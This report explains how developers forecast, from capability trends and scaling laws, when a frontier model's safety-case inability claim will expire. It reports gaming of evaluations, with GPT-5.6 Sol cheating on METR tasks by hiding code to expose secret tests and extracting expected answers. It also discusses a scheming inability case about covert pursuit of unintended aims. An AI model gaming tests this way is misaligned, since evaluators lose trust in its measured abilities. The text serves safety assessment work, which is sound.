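# Forecasting from capability trends when an AI model's inability claim will expire

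## What an inability claim says and how it can stop being true

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. They often justify a release with an inability claim, which is the claim that the model lacks the ability to cause a specified serious harm. For example, a developer might claim that its model could not help an amateur break into the control systems of a power grid, whatever the amateur tried. The claim describes one model at one moment, and models improve, so developers and outside evaluators look at how test results have risen from model to model and try to estimate when the claim will stop being true.

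Inability claims are usually made as part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other fields, including the car industry and healthcare, have since adopted them. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show that it is safe enough. A case needs an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope states who may use the system, which later modifications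 the case covers and how long the case holds, so an expiry date belongs there.

Inability is one of several arguments a developer can make for a model's safety. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of the security service vouches for the diamond (deference). An inability claim has to hold without any restrictions on the model, even if anyone could download it.

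### From a cyberattack to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out what such a claim needs underneath it, with cyberattacks as their example. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood argument, and because developers at the time mostly relied on it anyway, often without spelling it out. Their main claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They get from there to something a laboratory can test in three steps:

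1. Risk models. A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the template a person with no technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and so becomes as effective as someone a tier higher, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Developers should test at least the easiest risk models, since a model that cannot help with the least demanding attacks probably cannot help with harder ones.
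2. Proxy tasks. Nobody can try the attack on a real power grid, so evaluators substitute safe exercises that call for similar skills. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set covers the discovery of weaknesses and another their exploitation.
3. Evaluation. Evaluators run the model on both sets, either by itself, under human supervision, or in the hands of human participants. They compare the scores with what people of each tier achieve without the model.

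If the model's scores on the exercises stay below the apprentice's, the conclusion is that it cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level. If the other risk models lead to the same result, it follows that the model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk through known kinds of attack.

The apprentice's level represents the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the inability claim no longer holds and stronger safeguards are due. The passing score on the exercises is only a proxy for this threshold. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy works only if the exercises resemble real attacks and the evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do. Their claims are also all-or-nothing, although a real developer would be more confident of some than of others.

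These test results don't measure what the model will be able to do next year. But Clymer and colleagues' standard form of the argument includes the premise that the system will remain incapable of the proxy tasks throughout the deployment window, the period for which it operates under the case. This premise is a prediction, whereas all the others concern the model as it stands or the quality of the testing.

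### Three ways for the claim to fail

The same model can become more able after testing, or turn out to have been more able than the test showed. Measured ability depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) or more computing time. When the attacker is sophisticated, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep revising prompts, tools and training until performance stops improving. Someone else may still get better results. A state could fine-tune the model on a private database of software vulnerabilities without the evaluators ever knowing. New techniques also arrive after release. Clymer and colleagues point to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as one that substantially raised the effective abilities of language models.

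Trend extrapolation, which extends a past pattern into the future, helps somewhat with this. Buhl and colleagues' sketch includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it use tools and work in stages). They list a trend extrapolation among the evidence and require a new safety case once the buffer is used up. But the extrapolation needs data on how much models gain after release, which is a different series from scores at release, and neither series will reflect a secret database.

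A developer can also extend an old inability claim to a newer, stronger model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examine a published example in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, and had applied the argument to "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers objected that nothing measurable marked this boundary. They found a related assumption in the model's documentation. The company sets its alert thresholds so that, if a model stays under one, the company can assume that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the critical level either. That assumption is an implicit forecast of how fast ability grows.

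The reviewers were more troubled that the developer was working to build many of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. A model that understands its own situation is a better autonomous worker. Customers also have ordinary reasons to want the planning and creativity that stealth requires, and the understanding of other people's beliefs that deception requires. Barrett and colleagues conclude that a case of this kind needs its own argument for when it expires. They had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment or meant it as research, so the four-month window may never have mattered much. But every developer faces the same underlying problem, because each wants its next model to plan better than the last. Extrapolation is best suited to this problem because each point on a trend line is a new model, so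 extending the line gives a forecast for future models.

Finally, the threshold can move even if no model changes. Attackers invent new methods, defenders repair old weaknesses, and what an amateur can do without the model depends on what other tools are available. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask developers to monitor the threat landscape and to write a protocol for revising the safety case when it changes. This part of their template is underdeveloped. Feakins and colleagues criticise it for resting the claim about novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough. Goemans and colleagues also concede that harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and that developers have strong incentives against withdrawing a product.

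An inability claim can also be wrong because its threshold was misplaced from the start. Google DeepMind reasoned that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm. Barrett and colleagues dispute this by pointing to two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Privileged access and a lapse in ordinary controls were enough to cause this damage without any stealth. These were human errors, and they do not show that a model would have the same access. But if the lesson applies even partly to models, a model could be past the real threshold while its stealth scores are still low.

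The setting can also drift. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes how operators in aviation relax one safeguard after another because nothing has gone wrong, until the system runs at a higher risk than was approved. A company that gives the same model more tools and more users may be doing the same, and a model with more access needs less ability to do the same damage. Extrapolating from past scores hardly helps here, because an analyst sets the threshold by hand and the scores cannot show that it is too high.

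### Why the margin has to be large

The margin is the distance between a model's measured ability and the capability threshold. Clymer and colleagues want it to be large, mainly because a model may become more capable after release. They consider GPT-2, an early and weak language model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but for AI systems in general they find it hard to rule out that later changes, such as advances in scaffolding, will make them dangerous. The developer's own testers will probably not find the best scaffolding for a given task. The developer can therefore keep watching the model and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, which works only while the developer still controls the weights (the numerical parameters that anyone would need to run a copy). Or it can forecast the model's abilities, for example from the relation between training compute and ability, and show that a comfortable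 margin remains. Once the weights are public, the developer can rely only on the forecast and the margin.

A test that the model fails outright doesn't show the margin, meaning how far the model is from passing, because it might be one step short or ten. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model on components of the dangerous task and on easier versions of it. For example, if the dangerous task is an autonomous cyberattack in the wild and the model manages only an easy version, the margin is the difference in difficulty between the two.

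They rate the maximum strength of inability arguments as strong and their practicality as moderate to strong. They rate scalability, meaning whether an argument still works for very powerful systems, as weak. A higher rating would require an argument that works for systems able to automate at least half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. Systems that capable could probably also copy themselves across the internet and earn enough money to keep running, which is one of the abilities an inability claim has to rule out. The rating is a judgement, not an experimental result, but the reasoning is hard to dispute because general usefulness and dangerous ability depend on many of the same skills.

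Buhl and colleagues also conclude that if capabilities keep accelerating, systems will eventually cross the thresholds, and developers will have to argue instead that safeguards hold or that the model reliably refrains from harm. In 2024 there were no well-established methods for supporting either argument, and the stakes will be higher by the time anyone depends on them. The date of the crossing matters because developers need time after a warning to put safeguards in place, known as lead time. A developer that learns of the crossing on the day it happens will have no argument ready to replace the inability claim.

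### Keeping the claim under observation

Safety engineers object that most AI safety cases focus on the wrong moment. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they flew safely in tests. They want the safety case to cover everything from early design to retirement. Buhl and colleagues do call for updates after deployment, so the two groups differ partly in emphasis. A forecast answers at most half of the objection. It makes the safety case forward-looking, but it treats ability as something that arrives on its own, even though the developer decides what to train.

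A dynamic safety case is meant to keep the safety argument current. Denney and Pai trace it to their earlier work in aviation, which linked safety monitoring to changes in the written argument, and *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, December 2024) applied the idea to AI. The developer tracks indicators that show whether the assumptions of the case still hold. In forecasting, an indicator is the measured quantity whose trend the forecaster extends, such as a benchmark score. In safety engineering, an indicator also includes a limit. Denney and Pai define it as a metric, a threshold and an exposure, as in "no more than one runway overrun in a million taxi operations".

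UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators of this type and ties each one to a claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim is false if its indicator breaks its limit, but can also be false while the indicator stays within the limit. The standard does not accept lagging indicators, which count events that have already happened, on their own. It also requires leading indicators, which must warn of trouble early enough for people to react.

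A forecast crossing date, the date on which the forecaster expects a model to reach the capability threshold, can serve as a leading indicator. Call it T, today's date t and the lead time L. The indicator is in order as long as

T − t > L

Suppose safeguards take nine months and the forecast crossing is eighteen months away. If an unexpectedly strong model then shortens the forecast to eight months, the condition fails and work on safeguards is already late, even though nobody has built a dangerous model yet. In practice, the forecast crossing date T is a range or a probability distribution, so the condition becomes a cap on the probability that the crossing comes before t + L.

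Leading indicators are a weaker tool for AI models than for cars. Ratiu and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee the predictive power of leading indicators in advance, or that a warning will always leave enough time. The standard addresses this by comparing what the leading metrics predicted with what later happened, and recalibrating. A fleet of cars supplies data for that every day, but frontier models arrive only a few at a time. When the harm is a catastrophe, forecasters can't wait for it to happen to check their predictions, so they have to use later test results instead.

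Forecasting and using such a date takes four steps. First, the forecaster fits a trend to an indicator across successive models. The indicator is often the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Second, the forecaster identifies the level of the indicator that corresponds to the dangerous ability, perhaps with the help of precursor abilities, which are easier and should appear first. Third, the forecaster finds the crossing date, when the trend is projected to reach that threshold. Finally, the developer uses the date to set a margin, a rule for retesting and a condition under which the claim lapses.

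## Trends in measured ability over time

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and has applied it to more than thirty models. A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though people often misread it as how long the model can work unattended. The model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than the human.

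### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method in four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. In a three-second task, the solver picks out the shell script from four file names. In a 56-minute task, the solver writes a script that converts data from one format to another and has to infer the rules from examples. The longest tasks take a working day or more.
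2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, did the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task. For 21 tasks the researchers had no human time and estimated one.
3. Each model, with scaffolding for tool use, attempted every task about eight times. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its successes against the logarithm of task length.

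The curve has this formula:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task in human time and p(t) is the model's chance of success. The fit supplies the other two numbers. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

t = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

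A hypothetical model with h = 120 minutes and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, because the bracket equals one quarter at 80% success. It has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. A second model with the same h but a flatter curve, with β = 0.6, has an 80% horizon of only 12 minutes but a 30% chance at eight hours. Both models have the same headline figure of 120 minutes, even though the second is less reliable at short tasks and better at long ones.

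A model can reliably complete some tasks at its 50% horizon length and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

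### The doubling time depends on the fitted years

Kwa and colleagues plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, an increase of between eleven and twelve doublings. Across all the frontier models in between, they found a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). They also noted that o3 lay above the line and that progress might have sped up in 2024.

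In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the measurements with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table compares two of its doubling times with the original one. The last two columns are calculated from the doubling time.

| Models in the fit | Source | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time for a 32-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 2.8 years |
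| Since 2023 | METR, January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.8 years |
| Since 2024 | METR, January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A full month of human work (167 hours) is about 32 times as long. The trend reaches a month-long horizon in early 2027 or in the autumn of 2028, depending on which years are included in the fit.

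No time window for fitting the trend is neutral. A long window includes more models but averages over years in which developers trained models quite differently. A short window describes the current pace but relies on very few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for 2024 and 2025 and put little confidence in a trend fitted to those alone. METR's January table gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time in the fit since 2023, but no interval for the fit since 2024.

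The recent pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and can't expand as fast as before. Kwa and colleagues write that limits on compute could slow the trend and automated AI research could speed it up. METR's data showed no slowdown by the autumn of 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file as of October, gives a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days. But that series barely covers the strongest models, for reasons given below.

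Part of the difference between fits comes from the tasks rather than the models. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one, although the two sets of models largely overlap. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. That explanation seems right to me, and it makes forecasting harder because improving the test may also change the slope.

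### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

A forecast starts from the level of the newest model and moves along the slope, so an error in either one moves the date. If the level is wrong by a factor k, the date shifts by

doubling time × log₂(k)

If the estimated ability level is off by a factor of two, the forecast date is off by one doubling time. If it is off by a factor of ten, the date is off by about 23 months at the 207-day pace and about ten months at the 89-day pace. An error in the slope scales the whole wait, so it shifts the date more when the threshold is further away.

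Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's measured time horizon. Tasks that take humans the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for models, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon, and one with hard ones lowers it. These shifts move the whole trend line but don't change its slope much.

A correction in March 2026 lowered recent 50% horizon estimates by up to 20% but hardly changed the doubling time. Alexander Barry, in a note for METR (2026), explains that the fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made the curves slightly too flat and inflated the horizons of strong models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, which is roughly a quarter of a doubling, or five weeks of progress at the pace since 2023.

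Barry found larger uncertainties elsewhere. Task selection often moves a 50% horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Noise in the human times may inflate the best models' horizons by about 30%, though he can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. If he leaves out the tasks METR has made public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because it did so well on a handful of research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can matter.

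The curve also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by refitting METR's data with a more flexible curve. In their fit, difficulty for the models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily at other lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

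Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's ability score without converting it into human time, the rescaled scores almost coincided with METR's published horizons. METR's line may therefore track progress well even where its values in minutes are inaccurate. But they see no reason why the same relation between length and difficulty should hold for tasks longer than those in the suite, which end at about 30 hours, and extrapolating to a month-long horizon relies on that relation beyond 30 hours.

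### Success half the time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about AI progress, objects that 50% success is a low bar, since nobody would give work to an employee who fails half the time. Thomas Kwa largely agrees about practical use in a January 2026 note for METR. He writes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task.

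Time horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Kwa and colleagues found a four- to sixfold gap in 2025, and it is wider for some later models. Metavert lists Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% and 70 minutes for 80%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has 6.4 hours at 50% but 90 minutes at 80%, so which of the two ranks as stronger depends on the success rate used.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens a model's measured time horizon but barely changes the trend's slope, so it gives a later forecast date. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Barry showed how closely they are linked by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but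 its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. A 99% horizon cannot yet be measured. Kwa estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones among them.

For an inability claim, the low bar may be the more relevant one, because an attacker who can retry doesn't need a reliable assistant. Five independent attempts at 50% each give a 97% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent than that. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases all of a model's runs at a task ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Retries still help, but not on tasks the model always fails.

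### The people and the tasks behind the times

The writer Nathan Witkin has criticised METR's chart on two other grounds. The human sample is small and unrepresentative, and the tasks are artificial.

METR's data support the complaint about the sample, at least for the level of measured ability. A task typically has about four timed attempts. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on real changes to METR's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR accepts this and describes its task lengths as the time needed by a new hire or a freelancer with little prior context.

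If the contractors were slower by the same factor on every task, the slope would not change. Kwa replies to critics that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would barely affect the long-run doubling time. This is a good defence of the 207-day figure but a weaker one of the 89-day figure. METR timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Kwa reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the 2025 acceleration.

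On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated completion times, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect that annotators underestimated completion times, especially for the easiest problems, which would have lowered the measured time horizons of weaker models and made the trend steeper.

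Using better-paid and faster humans as the baseline might change forecasts less than one would expect. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares Opus 4.5 directly with METR's human results and finds that it had roughly caught up with them. If well-motivated people could do twice as well on the longest tasks, the model's horizon by this measure would be only about 36 minutes, but the estimated date of reaching human level would move only from early to late 2026.

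Two results also partly address Witkin's complaint about artificial tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. In METR's follow-up work on other fields, the horizon for operating a computer by sight was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but the trend was again exponential. Both results suggest that the choice of tasks affects the measured level of ability more than the trend.

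However, the slope of the trend is not reliable. Developers can train directly on anything that a program can grade, and the more they do so, the faster benchmark scores may outpace performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that time horizons on real work inside OpenAI grew more slowly than METR's trend predicts. The test can also have few tasks in the range of lengths that matters for a given generation of models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an estimate could depend on just 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none between two and four hours.

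### The ceiling of the task suite

By early 2026, the test was almost too easy to measure the models' abilities. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. According to Barry, METR tested an early version, which seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April.

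The ceiling also affects the trend line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, follows METR's fitting rule and omits models whose 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. This excludes unreliable values, but also the newest and strongest models, which are the ones needed to detect a change of pace.

Cheating caused a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested on the same software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends on how evaluators score these runs:

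| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | — |

The lowest and highest values are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 20 months at the pace since 2023. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR considers none of the values robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly from benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly from the long-term trend itself, so Sol can't serve as an independent check on that trend.

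Extending a benchmark to longer tasks takes many hours of skilled work. Four timed attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for tasks of 16 hours to five days. The post also says that the uncertainty intervals are too wide to show the trend over short periods. Even the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, overlap substantially. This imprecision matters for safety cases that last only months, and METR has itself extended the trend by six months to bound what OpenAI might develop.

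METR published a larger update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. An inability claim that depends on poor judgement might therefore stay true for longer than one that depends on poor coding, but a single round of results can't show how fast judgement is improving.

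### Cyber tasks and a composite index

For the claim that a model can't help with a serious cyberattack, a trend on cyber tasks is more relevant than one on general software tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures a cyber time horizon. It estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported two models above both trends.

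If a model is two doublings short of a capability threshold, it would reach the threshold in 16 months by the November estimate and in a little over nine by the February estimate. A developer whose safeguards take nine months to build would have about seven months to spare under the first forecast and almost none under the second. The two models above the trend lines may reflect another change in slope, or they may have been unusually good at cyber tasks. In either case, a forecast from the older lines would have given too late a date for their level of ability.

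The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, so it does not depend on a single suite. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates the index using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' ability together, based on which models do well on which benchmarks. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high score, and new benchmarks can extend the scale when old ones become too easy.

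In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Both the index and METR's series show faster progress from 2024, so it is less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the whole acceleration. The two are not fully independent because they cover many of the same models and favour work that is easy to grade. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions in its account of a METR report.

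The index has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch AI does not tie its scores to anything outside the benchmarks, such as human working time. A forecaster can extend the trend line to a score of 180, but somebody still has to work out what a model with that score could do.

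## Predicting a larger model from smaller and earlier ones

A trend over calendar time combines the effects of everything that changed between releases, including the amount of computing, the algorithms and the data. Developers can also extrapolate along training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. They train a series of small models, measure how the results improve with compute, and extend the curve to the large model they plan to build. This forecast is for a specific training run and can be made before the run starts.

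### Why loss is easier to predict than ability

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it does this: the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula for how loss falls as models grow:

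L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Researchers fit the constants to small training runs. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so if a developer raises N and D together, the part of the loss above e falls as a power of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about the same fraction of that part, or 29% if the exponent is 0.15.

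The loss curve is smooth partly because loss is an average over a vast number of small predictions, some of which improve at every scale. A task score averages over far fewer items, and each is usually marked right or wrong. Many tasks also require the model to get a series of steps all correct. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 50% of the time, it completes the task 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it completes the task 11% of the time, and at 95% it does so 60% of the time. Steady progress on the steps therefore appears in the task score as a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

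Some task scores are still predictable. In 2023, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast its pass rate on a set of short programming problems. But Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that this kind of prediction works when the smaller models already have some success at the task. An inability claim usually concerns a task that every existing model fails.

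In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities as "emergent" if models score no better than chance up to a certain size and then improve quickly. If dangerous abilities appear this way, scores of zero from smaller models give no warning. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. When they replaced all-or-nothing scores with a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, the improvement looked gradual.

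Snell and colleagues dispute that this settles the matter. They still found a sudden rise on two standard question-answering tests when they scored probabilities instead of answers. They also note that the measure people care about may itself be all-or-nothing. This matters more for safety, since an attacker either gets into the power grid or doesn't. A smooth measure helps the forecaster only if the outcome can be reliably predicted from it.

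### From loss to a multiple-choice score

A year later, Schaeffer's group examined where that route breaks down. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), they took five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the calculation that turns loss into accuracy:

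1. The model assigns a loss to the correct answer, given the question.
2. Raising e to the power of minus that loss gives the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed answers gives the correct answer's share among them.
4. The model's choice is the listed answer with the largest share. The question counts as right if that answer is correct.

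The first two steps involve only the correct answer. From the third step on, the result also depends on the wrong answers. In this invented example, a small and a large model from the same family answer the same four-way question:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Probabilities of the three wrong answers | 0.004, 0.003, 0.003 | 0.050, 0.006, 0.004 |
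| Loss on the correct answer | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Correct answer's share | 50% | 40% |
| Result | right | wrong |

The large model gives the correct answer four times as much probability as the smaller model does, so its loss is much lower. It still gets the question wrong because one plausible wrong answer gained even more probability. The probability of the correct answer is therefore not enough to predict whether a model will answer correctly.

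Schaeffer and colleagues calculated how closely a model's score on each question followed compute across a model family. On a science test called ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the model's loss. That fell to about 40% when the score was the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed answers, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score is continuous, but using it did not restore the correlations because it also depends on the wrong answers.

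Such fluctuations don't cancel out, even over a large test. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the score changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct answer, so gains and losses need not balance. The group suggests forecasting the probability of every wrong answer on every question, but doesn't know whether anyone can do that accurately. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters. A task with no listed answers, such as writing a working exploit, avoids this problem but not the problem of chained steps.

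In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-analysed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining loss. After transforming the scores, they found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. A different curve might fit the other 61%, but a forecaster who has only small models can't easily tell whether a given task will follow the linear law.

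### Placing public models on shared dimensions

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead collected standard benchmark scores for 77 published models from 21 families. They applied principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying dimensions along which the scores vary together. Three dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.

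Their forecast has two parts. In the first, a model's position S on these dimensions rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute C:

S = θ × log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. In the second part, the score on a harder task is a sigmoid function of S that is the same for all families, so models from different companies can all contribute to one fit. The researchers can also express any model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it, which resembles the "effective compute" in some developers' retest rules.

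Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curves to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei's group had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. With enough models plotted, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves, and the researchers could often forecast where performance would rise. Training compute alone predicted this much less well. The researchers also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the forecasts held up well. This is better evidence than a fit to old data, because nobody could have tuned the curves to the new models.

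"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" also used weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 work as agents, which take many actions in a row instead of answering a question. The predictions were accurate, and they weighted programming ability heavily. But they were tested on only two models on one benchmark and one model on the other. Predicting the emergent tasks also required some weaker models that scored slightly above chance, so the method doesn't solve the problem of forecasting a task on which every weaker model scores zero.

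### A forecast of agent scores for January 2026

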